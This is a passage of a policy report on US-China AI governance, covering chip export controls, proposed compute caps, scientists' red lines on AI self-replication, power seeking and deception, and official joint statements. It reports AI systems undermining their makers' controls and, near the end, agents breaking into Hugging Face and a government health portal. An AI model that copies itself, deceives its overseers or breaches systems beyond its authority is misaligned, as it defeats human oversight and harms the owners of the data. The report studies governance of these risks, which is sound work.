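The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, China's commerce ministry had said the rule deviated from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian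 Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

### Why a cap can look like containment

American export controls limit the number of chips or their combined speed, and a negotiated cap would do the same. The two differ in who agrees to the limit and whom it binds.

| Limit | What it counts | Level | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion framework (2025, never enforced) | Chip performance a country may import | National quotas, zero for China | Countries outside the US-led group |
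| H200 rule (January 2026) | Chips of one type shipped | Half of US shipments of that type | Exporters to China and Macau |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip performance a data centre provides to one company | About 760 H100s without a licence | Companies from China and other restricted countries |
| MIRI draft | Chips kept together outside a monitored facility | 16 H100-equivalents | Every country that signs |
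| Keep the Future Human | Speed at which a model runs | About 100,000 H100s | Every country that signs |

The 50% condition on H200s resembles the naval ratio of 1922, except that it covers new shipments of one product and China never agreed to it. If the United States proposed a ratio of chip stocks, a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Washington wanted China to agree to a limit Washington was already imposing.

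American documents encourage that suspicion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) describes one package of rules as designed to "further impair" China's ability to make advanced chips. Even the January 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, was partly meant to ensure, in the bureau's words, that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". A freeze at today's stocks would serve that purpose, but an equal ceiling would undermine it by allowing China to draw level. Official American policy therefore already favours the kind of cap that China has more reason to refuse.

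In September 2026, Chinese state media gave some indication of how Beijing might respond to a cap. The heads of three American companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, had called for slower development of the most advanced models. *China Daily* called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A *Global Times* editorial called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned more generally that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI.

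Anthropic's record made the accusation easy to believe. In May it published a report arguing that frontier models still required advanced chips and warning that Chinese laboratories could close most of the gap by using loopholes in the export controls. Four months later its chief executive called for frontier development to slow down. Someone who fears powerful AI could sincerely hold both views, but to Beijing both look like ways to keep China behind.

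The editorials are still weak evidence about a treaty, because state newspapers were responding to company executives and neither government had proposed a compute cap. *China Daily* also complained that a global safety framework without China "is not quite global". Drafting a cap jointly would partly address that objection. The reaction suggests that a proposal would do better coming from both governments at once, or from a third country, than from Washington or an American AI company.

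Trump and Xi reached their understanding on human control of military decisions three days after BIS released the rule, despite the chip dispute. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, China's account of the meeting called for AI to stay under human control and did not mention chip controls. The two governments could evidently discuss what AI may do without discussing chips, but they could hardly leave chips out of talks about a compute cap.

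### What Washington gets without a treaty

Export controls already give the United States part of what it would get from a cap, because they slow the growth of Chinese compute. They also leave American developers free to build as much as they like, whereas a joint cap would require Washington to restrict those developers too. In return, the United States would gain limits on chips that export controls cover poorly or not at all, including those China makes itself and those already smuggled in.

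The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November export-control rule might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue, because other customers were waiting for the chips. If she is right, the policy costs the United States much less than even a moderately strict cap on its own companies would.

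The controls would also keep China from reaching an equal cap quickly. If both countries accepted a ceiling of 5 million H100-equivalents, the cap would allow China to add about 3.3 million to its stock. All the H200s that Washington had approved by May would supply less than a quarter of that, and Huawei makes too few chips to supply the rest quickly. Beijing could fairly argue that a right to own chips is of little use while the United States forbids their sale. It would probably want the treaty to suspend the controls while China's stock is below the ceiling.

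### Registers, tracking and back doors

To enforce a cap, each government would have to know how many chips the other has, and probably where they are. China has already treated such knowledge as a threat. In July 2025, soon after Washington allowed H20 sales to resume, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, meaning hidden ways to spy on it or control it, as James recounts. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. At the time, members of Congress were proposing that exported chips report their location. Such a function would tell an American authority where a chip is, which could help with either arms-control inspection or spying.

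According to Fudan University, the H200 sales also made China more concerned that someone might tamper with chips on the way, because they had to pass through the United States for testing and taxation. Beijing had reportedly planned from the start to keep H200s out of the armed forces, sensitive agencies, critical infrastructure and state-owned companies.

Beijing may also have found the security argument useful for promoting domestic chips. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, and either would lead China to reject a register run by Americans. Yet the November rule creates something close to such a register. Each month, exporters must report the product, performance, quantity and ultimate destination of every shipment to American-owned sites in the five newly controlled countries. Data centres elsewhere will have to find out which of their customers have Chinese owners to keep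 receiving chips.

A joint register would face another difficulty in China, where companies may be using smuggled chips. According to a study described by The Indian Express, leading Chinese models contain numerical patterns which suggest that developers trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed to be sold to China. A company that declared such chips to inspectors would be giving American prosecutors evidence of smuggling, so Washington might have to promise an amnesty to get an honest count. An amnesty would not require the United States to supply any new chips, but it would reward the companies that had broken its rules.

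### Chips made in China

Domestic production makes China's AI chips harder to count from outside. Analysts can estimate the number of Nvidia chips in a country from sales and customs records, but customs records don't cover Huawei chips that are both made and used in China. Chinese companies made more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek-V4 can run on several kinds of domestic chip. Negotiators would need Beijing's production data or inspections of Chinese factories to get an accurate figure.

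China's domestic chips also weaken American leverage, but how much depends on the measure. The 41% is a share of chips shipped, and a typical Chinese chip does less work than a good Nvidia one. China looks much weaker when measured by compute, with Epoch AI forecasting that Huawei will produce under 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips and the systems around them. But Beijing's treatment of the H200 shows that the government will accept a shortage now to support an industry that American rules cannot control.

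American leverage is therefore probably greatest now, before Chinese factories catch up. Beijing has the opposite reason to wait, if it believes they will.

### Chips as payment for a cap

Linking the controls to a cap could also help negotiators. Washington could offer to relax the controls in return for a cap, and it has few other things that China wants as much. CFR's analysis of the talks and Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* both consider using the controls as leverage. On the Chinese side, Fudan University calls the chip issue the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI.

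Neither government appears to have publicly proposed easing chip export controls in exchange for a compute cap, or to have rejected the idea outright. China's commerce ministry has demanded that the United States remove the controls, as something China is owed. According to Fudan University, China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. Trading chips for a cap would be a larger form of conditional approval, because China's access to chips would depend on a treaty.

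Trump has already loosened the controls once, asking for a 25% payment on H200 chips in return. The terms included rules on testing and customer screening, but no Chinese commitment on AI safety. In November he suggested that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That gives Beijing some reason to wait for the chips instead of agreeing to a treaty to get them. Bessent took a harder position, saying that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy and that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

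A sale is also hard to reverse. If China left the agreement a year after receiving a million chips, it would still have the chips, and they would work for years. Washington could deliver them in batches, each dependent on a successful inspection, but China would keep any chips already delivered.

Rented compute would be easier to take back, because an overseas data centre can close a customer's account in a day. The November rule has just restricted this form of access, but BIS decides licence applications case by case. An American negotiator who wanted a reversible concession could therefore offer Chinese companies licences to rent well above 760 H100s without changing the rule. China would value this access less because Washington could withdraw it so easily. Fudan University doubts that Beijing will build critical computing infrastructure on foreign supplies that it considers unstable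 or uncontrollable. Washington gave Beijing reason to see American supplies that way when it banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July.

Congress could make an American promise even less reliable. The president can loosen the controls by regulation, and the January 2026 rule took effect without a public comment period, but Congress can write stricter controls into law. The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Another bill, which Congress was considering in November, would stop Chinese companies from using American computing resources overseas. Members of both parties have pressed Nvidia over China's access to its chips. Beijing would probably ask for a commitment that could survive a change of president or a vote in Congress, and few legislators seem ready to give one.

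China's pursuit of self-reliance means the United States would have to offer more in return for a cap. The Chinese government has left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, so it is unlikely to accept a strict cap to get more of them. It might want Blackwells, but it would have more use for high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools, which would help Huawei expand and make China less dependent on American export decisions. Washington would find those concessions hardest to make, because a stronger Chinese chip industry would permanently reduce its leverage.

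Americans who take the danger of advanced AI most seriously are often the least willing to sell the chips. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, and his co-author Tal Feldman argued that if AI is advancing toward superintelligence, the United States should tighten the controls as far as it can enforce them. Sullivan called the H200 decision "nuts", according to Brookings. The Brookings commentary favours looser controls because it assumes that progress has plateaued, but anyone who believes that would see little need for a cap. Bessent, by contrast, described one model in the spring of 2026 as "a step change". An official who wanted a cap and would loosen chip controls to get it would have to believe that powerful AI is close and that China's promise to observe the cap is worth more than keeping China short of chips.

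The trade also makes more sense for some caps than for others. Aguirre's plan puts a ceiling on each model but does not limit the national total, so China could receive several hundred thousand chips and still comply. The MIRI draft sets a very low cap, which would not allow either country to train a new frontier model with those chips. Under that draft, the trade would give China more of the hardware most useful for breaking the agreement.

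## Red lines in joint statements by Chinese and Western experts

Chinese and Western experts have written red lines together despite the dispute over chips. In March 2024, seventeen months after the first broad American export controls, scientists from both sides signed a list of five in Beijing. Supporters of the common view often cite that list. How useful it is for predicting what the two governments would sign depends on who the scientists were, what the list requires and whether either government listens to them.

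### How the International Dialogues work

Four computer scientists started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. A non-profit called the Safe AI Forum organises the meetings with local partners. The Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory was one of two Chinese co-hosts in 2025. The fifth and latest meeting took place in London in April 2026, in partnership with the University of Oxford, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*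 (2026).

The participants write each statement themselves in two to four days. In Beijing they spent the first day on research and possible regulation, and had agreed on a statement by the end of it. On the second day they presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads and discussed it with them. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' press release, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Signatories appear by name and job title, and no government or company signs. A statement therefore needs the consent only of the people who accepted the organisers' invitation.

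The newsletter AI Safety in China counted 24 signatories to the Beijing statement, including Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. Thirteen of the 24 were Chinese or worked for Chinese institutions, going by the list in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They included the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two companies that build large models. Nobody from a leading American developer signed. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed the next two statements, but the best-known red lines have had more support from Chinese industry than from American industry.

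### The five Beijing red lines

The signatories said their list was not exhaustive. The table below summarizes the wording IDAIS published and identifies the terms negotiators would have to define.

| Red line | What no AI system should do | Terms left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system of similar or greater ability, without human approval and help | "explicit", "approval", "assistance" |
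| Power seeking | Act to increase its own power and influence too far | "unduly" |
| Assisting weapon development | Greatly help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | "autonomously", "serious" |
| Deception | Be able to mislead designers or regulators repeatedly about whether it could or would cross the other lines | "consistently" |

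Under the replication red line, a laboratory may use AI to write training code, choose data and test designs for its next model, and may copy the finished model onto ten thousand servers, provided that people approve the work and take part in it. The line does not limit the speed of that work or the ability of the resulting model. A government could therefore sign and keep its whole national AI programme, as long as its laboratories did not want to remove people from the process altogether.

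Read literally, though, the wording requires human assistance as well as approval. If an AI system designs, trains and tests its own successor with a research director's approval but nobody's help, it has crossed the line. The rule also covers what a system is able to do, so a system that could copy itself without help breaks it even if its owners have approved every copy.

In another respect, the line is too loose, because it requires a human's approval without specifying which human. A criminal who instructs a model to spread itself across other people's computers, and helps it get past the first password, has given both explicit approval and assistance. Governments would presumably want to name the people entitled to approve, such as a licensed developer or a regulator. They would also have to decide whether a single approval can cover a thousand changes to a model.

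The red line on weapons could restrict the two governments more than it appears to. Both countries belong to the biological and chemical weapons conventions, so they have already made that part of the promise. But weapons of mass destruction normally include nuclear weapons, and the line applies to "actors" in general, with no exception for states. An American or Chinese weapons laboratory that used AI to design a better nuclear warhead would cross it. Negotiators would almost certainly add an exception for the nuclear powers, or limit the line to terrorists and other private groups.

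The cyberattack line includes no such demand, since it covers only attacks a system carries out autonomously. Intelligence agencies could keep using AI in operations that their officers order and direct. Power seeking is the vaguest of the five. An AI agent that rents extra servers to finish a job has slightly increased its power, and nothing in the statement helps a tester decide when such an increase becomes undue. The deception line exists to protect the other four, because a test for self-copying, for example, is useless if the model can hide the ability from testers.

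### Numbers in the Beijing statement

The Beijing signatories also wanted governments to immediately set up registers for models and training runs "above certain compute or capability thresholds". The signatories, thirteen Chinese and eleven other experts, gave no figure, but they accepted in writing that an amount of compute can trigger a legal duty. They saw registration as a way to enforce the red lines, because a government can hardly test a model if it does not know about the large training run that produced it.

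The scientists' other requests would cost developers more. Developers would have to show convincingly that a system will not cross the lines, for example through experiments or mathematical proofs. Countries would have to pass an international audit against common standards to sell into world markets. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This spending requirement suggests that the scientists had no objection to numerical obligations as such, even expensive ones, although they didn't propose one for compute.

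### What the other four statements added and dropped

At the first meeting, held near Oxford in 2023, participants called for red lines but did not name any. They wanted any system that crossed a line to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies, according to the text in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). They also recommended compulsory registration of models above a capability threshold, and government monitoring of large data centres. In Beijing five months later, they named the lines and added a compute threshold for registration, but they left out the automatic shutdown and wrote more generally of "levers" to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating.

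The English and Chinese versions of the Oxford text differ. In English, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their most advanced systems will not cross the red lines. In Chinese, they must prove this to obtain the regulators' approval, which is much closer to requiring a licence. The difference did no harm in a statement by scientists, but in a treaty each government could rely on the version it preferred.

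In Venice in September 2024, the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) refers back to the Beijing red lines and adds early-warning thresholds, levels of ability that suggest a model may be close to crossing a red line. A model below such a threshold would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system is safe, and a state could forbid further training until independent experts had approved it. No other IDAIS text comes as close to a ceiling on training, but the model's abilities trigger the restriction, and a good enough safety case lifts it.

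The Venice signatories also wanted research on ways for states to check one another's "declarations of significant training runs". They suggested independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. Inspectors would need much the same tools to enforce a compute cap. The signatories also revised the Beijing spending target, asking for global research funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of worldwide spending on AI research and development.

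The Shanghai statement of July 2025 concerned deception. Its signatories, including the Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, said that some existing AI systems had shown the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' controls. According to IDAIS's summary, they asked for compulsory safety evaluations, systems that are safe by design, and "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checking. If the full rule matched that summary, it would restrict what AI systems do, unlike the Beijing ban on abilities.

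The London statement contains no red lines. It is about people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and mentions loss of control only as a later danger. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the text in both languages. The signatories expected that within a year, private groups with very little capacity would gain some state-level means of cyberattack. They proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber ability that would trigger testing and, if necessary, a delay in a model's release, and they wanted a "legal compact" to make this binding.

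This is a considerable change from Beijing, where many of the same people had wanted no system to be able to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. By April 2026 they judged that some frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. They did not call for those systems to be withdrawn, but recommended identity checks on users and early access for defenders to repair flaws before a wider release. The scientists may have turned to managing the ability once it had arrived because they could no longer expect anyone to prohibit it, or they may simply have chosen the most urgent topic for a three-day meeting. Their latest joint text also omits the prohibition on self-copying and self-improvement.

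The London statement's focus on criminals and terrorists suits two rival governments, since neither has to give up anything its own forces do. But the proposed delays, if applied strictly, might hold up Chinese developers more often than American ones, and Beijing would notice the difference. The signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and no one can recall. Many of China's leading models are open-weight, while the strongest American ones are mostly closed. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, consider Chinese open models riskier and cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused requests about biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

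The London text also defines its central term, "non-state actors", differently in English and Chinese. An English footnote defines them as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities that have the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The official Chinese translation defines them as actors without government authorisation. A private hacking firm working for an intelligence agency could therefore meet the English definition but not the Chinese one.

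### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025 a much larger group took up the idea in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which had more than 200 signatories, including nine former heads of state and ten Nobel laureates, according to the site Blog Watch. The French centre CeSIA, The Future Society and the Berkeley research centre that Russell founded led the call, The Verge Today reported. They launched it around the opening of the UN General Assembly, where the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa mentioned it in a speech.

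The short appeal calls for "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing agreements and companies' voluntary commitments, and for holding every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The campaign's website gives examples, including a red line on self-improvement, but leaves the choice to governments. That makes the appeal easy to support. A former president who mainly fears autonomous weapons can sign alongside a scientist who fears losing control of AI, so the number of signatories does not show how many would accept any particular prohibition.

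The examples do not include superintelligence. One critic asked the organisers whether they had left it out to attract signatories, and worried that the omission would make the subject seem less serious. The reply was that the line on self-improvement already covers the systems that would lead to superintelligence. That is true only if developers cannot reach superintelligence while people still approve each step. The Beijing wording would let them try, whereas the MIRI draft would stop them at 10²⁴ FLOP regardless of who had approved the run. A more practical objection in the same discussion was that laboratories already use AI to write code and help train models, so a workable ban might have to target only fully autonomous self-improvement, and a company could then comply by having someone approve the AI's decisions without reviewing them.

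Consensus becomes harder as the list of red lines grows. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a workshop in Athens that considered seven areas, including lethal autonomous weapons, human rights and the manipulation of children. Its red lines had notable support in group discussions but did not represent "full consensus among participants". The United States and China disagree about human rights in general, so a list that includes human rights would be harder for them to sign than the five red lines from the Beijing meeting.

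The former leaders and laureates who signed the Global Call are also a poor guide to opinion in China, and research by Chinese scientists is more informative. Zeng, Guan and colleagues, who work at two Beijing institutes, argue for clear red lines to prevent AI from threatening human existence. They would apply these red lines both to AI systems and to the people and organisations responsible for them. Yi Zeng signed the first three IDAIS statements.

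### Nuclear command systems and human control

The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a separate Track II dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. Its participants are closer to government. By 2025 a former under secretary of defense for policy headed the American delegation, according to Brookings (2025).

Two participants published proposals in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describes both. Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications systems or its strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University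 proposed that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also called for protection for energy, finance and healthcare, and a military hotline for incidents involving AI.

They worry that a mistake could look like an attack. An autonomous program might malfunction or exceed its orders inside a rival's nuclear network, and the rival might have only minutes to decide whether someone had sent it deliberately. Each country gains if the other's machines stay out of such systems, and each can still order an attack itself. Premises 1 and 2 are therefore strongest here. But these rules cover only use, and neither author's reported proposals would restrict a laboratory that wanted to automate its research.

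Jiang also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both countries could sign the same agreement and still allow their machines very different amounts of autonomy. One army might accept a commander's morning approval of a list of targets as meaningful control, while the other requires a decision before every strike. The Beijing scientists' phrase "explicit human approval" could be interpreted just as differently.

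This dialogue has made slow progress on definitions. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* reports that at the ninth meeting, in Munich, the two teams discussed the first six terms of a glossary, including autonomy and autonomous weapons. They eventually produced what Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* calls "parallel glossaries". These help each side understand the other, but a treaty would need a single set of definitions.

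Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. The hotline has critics too. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials did not answer American calls on the existing military line in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. In her view, no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leadership has settled on a response. That could take days, and an AI incident might be over in minutes.

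Chinese participants do not expect much more than this. In May 2026 a Tsinghua scholar called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow topics such as safety testing, shared terminology and incident channels, according to AI Safety in China. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested extending the existing understanding on human control of nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers.

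### How much a signature is worth

The scientists gave up very little by signing. The heads of Chinese AI companies who signed in Beijing would have had to register their models and prove them safe only if their government had turned the statement into law. The participants were also self-selected. A Chinese engineer who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy, or an American official who thinks any limit would help China, is unlikely to spend three days drafting a warning about it. The statements therefore don't show how common the fear of runaway AI is in either country.

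Chinese signatures may reveal more about government opinion than American ones. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both have state backing, and two of the Shanghai signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry. People in such posts would probably not sign a text that Beijing strongly opposed, so their signatures suggest that officials at least tolerate it. The concern has also reached senior levels in other ways. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, publicly warned that summer that humans could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

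Access to officials has been less consistent on the American side. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials after its Beijing and Shanghai sessions. Its account of the Venice session mentions policymakers and a former president of Ireland, but no serving American official. The Brookings dialogue has better connections in Washington, and several writers credit it with results. MacCarthy and Schonander write that it helped prepare the two governments' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and China-US Focus makes a similar claim for Track II talks in general. These claims are hard to test because governments rarely say where they got an idea, and the people who do say tend to favour dialogue.

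The case of Cold War scientists is better documented. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together researchers from the West and the Soviet Union. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits the conferences with influencing several treaties, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, and presents IDAIS as a similar effort. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted the Venice meeting and has an interest in the comparison, but the history of the ABM Treaty gives the comparison some support.

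At a Pugwash conference in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that defences against missiles would drive the other side to build more missiles. Their Soviet colleagues were mostly unconvinced, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument from President Lyndon Johnson's delegation in 1967. Soviet scientists kept discussing it with the Americans and at home, and in 1972 the two governments agreed to limit missile defences. The scientists' discussions were only one cause of the agreement. The systems were also expensive, many engineers doubted that they would work, and the American programme had barely survived a vote in the Senate.

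Pugwash thus helped one government see its own interest differently, but this took eight years, and AI developers may not leave diplomats that much time. Pugwash now works on AI too. Its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026) dealt with nuclear command and autonomous weapons, close to the subject Sisson and Jiang chose.

### No joint text endorses a compute cap

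The ABM Treaty capped each country at 200 interceptor missiles, 100 at each of two sites. Scientists' talks can therefore contribute to an agreement on a numerical cap, even between rivals who distrust each other more than the United States and China do now.

The talks on AI have produced nothing comparable. None of the IDAIS statements from Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London contains a numerical ceiling on compute, and IDAIS's summary of the Shanghai statement mentions none. Neither the appeal for global red lines nor the reported proposals of Sisson and Jiang contain one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists research topics, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. The detailed caps, proposed by MIRI and Aguirre, have only Western authors.

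That supports the common view, but only modestly. Chinese participants may have refused to discuss a cap while the United States was restricting their chips. The scientists may have thought it better to limit capability than compute, or no one may have put a cap on the agenda. The published texts don't show which explanation is right. Participants in Shanghai almost certainly knew of the idea of a cap, since one signatory, Max Tegmark, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre.

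A future meeting could test the prospects for a compute cap more easily by trying to set the registration threshold that the Beijing signatories left unspecified. Chinese and American scientists could, for example, agree to register every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, which would not require any developer to cancel a run. If they could not agree even on that, a cap would have little chance.

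## What the two governments have said and agreed

The scientists spoke only for themselves, which made it easier to write prohibitions. The two governments, which would have to enforce whatever they signed, have used more general language. Both have endorsed human control of AI, and in 2024 they applied that principle to the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed on a compute cap, and no known text endorsed by both forbids AI systems from copying or improving themselves.

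### Opening positions in 2023

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after Washington extended its chip controls. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. It also asserts that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes unilateral coercion that disrupts the supply of AI technology. A rule on human control would fit this position easily, but a freeze on chip stocks would not, because it would commit China to about a seventh as much compute as the United States.

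President Joe Biden's executive order on AI followed on 30 October and included two compute thresholds for reporting. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of computing clusters had to report any capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. The order did not cap compute. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California later used the same 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in a law that requires developers of larger models to report serious safety incidents.

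Chinese regulators look at what a company does with a model. Since August 2023, any company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities, however little compute the model took to train. Neither national government now appears to use training compute to decide which models to regulate at home. Washington has dropped the idea and Beijing has never adopted it, so negotiators would have to introduce it to agree on even a joint threshold.

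Two days after Biden's order, both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. The declaration warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI that does not do what its makers want. The signatories promised to study these risks together and to develop their own policies, while accepting that their approaches might differ. The declaration bans nothing and sets no numerical limits, but it is useful evidence for the first premise, that neither side wants AI to escape control, because both governments acknowledged the danger.

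### Geneva and Lima in 2024

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their first official talks devoted to AI. They issued no joint statement. The US government said its delegation raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese government said its delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry, so chips came up even though nobody was negotiating a compute cap. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

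The governments cooperated more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution, co-sponsored by China, on safe and trustworthy AI. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution, co-sponsored by the United States, on helping poorer countries develop AI. Both resolutions are non-binding and required no changes from developers in either country.

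Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. It is the closest they have come to an official red line, because it reserves a particular decision for humans. However, it limits only how AI is used and doesn't affect AI laboratories.

Both governments gave up very little by agreeing. The United States had already committed in 2022 to keeping a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders, who keep nuclear forces under tight central control, had little reason to hand that decision to software. Even so, American officials had urged China to make the same commitment for at least six months before Xi did. The two leaders did not define human control or say how either country would check the other's compliance.

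### From South Korea to the White House

American officials became more hostile to international rules on AI after Trump returned to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States refused to sign a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed. In July China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with its headquarters in Shanghai. In September Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

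When Xi met Trump in South Korea on 30 October 2025, he listed AI among subjects for cooperation, along with money laundering, telecom fraud and infectious diseases, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025). The White House's response was unclear. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two leaders agreed to resume government talks on AI.

Before Xi's return visit in September, Bessent called for guardrails and closer communication between the "world's two leading AI powers", as IANS's *Trump-Xi talks to address AI guardrails* (2026) reported. Trump was less interested in guardrails, writing that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House on 24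 September, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* saw some openness to setting boundaries in his remarks, in contrast to Trump's.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's version of these commitments, and the two are so similar that officials had probably agreed on the wording beforehand.

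The two governments' accounts differ slightly in terminology. Washington called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, while Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "AI". This difference over a name suggests that the governments will need time to agree on a definition of "self-improvement".

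The next exchange was due in November, but neither government seems to have publicised one separate from the leaders' meeting that month. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it created. Trump also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

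### What the incident channel would require

Even a practical arrangement like an incident channel would require the governments to agree on what counts as an incident. The policy analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. In recent incidents, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

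An agent that copied itself to somebody else's server without permission would meet Triolo's description. The channel could therefore lead officials to define much the same event that a red line on autonomous replication would forbid, although the governments would only have to tell each other about it. An incident threshold differs from a red line in the same way that a compute threshold differs from a cap. If Washington and Beijing agreed on when to notify each other, they would have part of the text of a prohibition.

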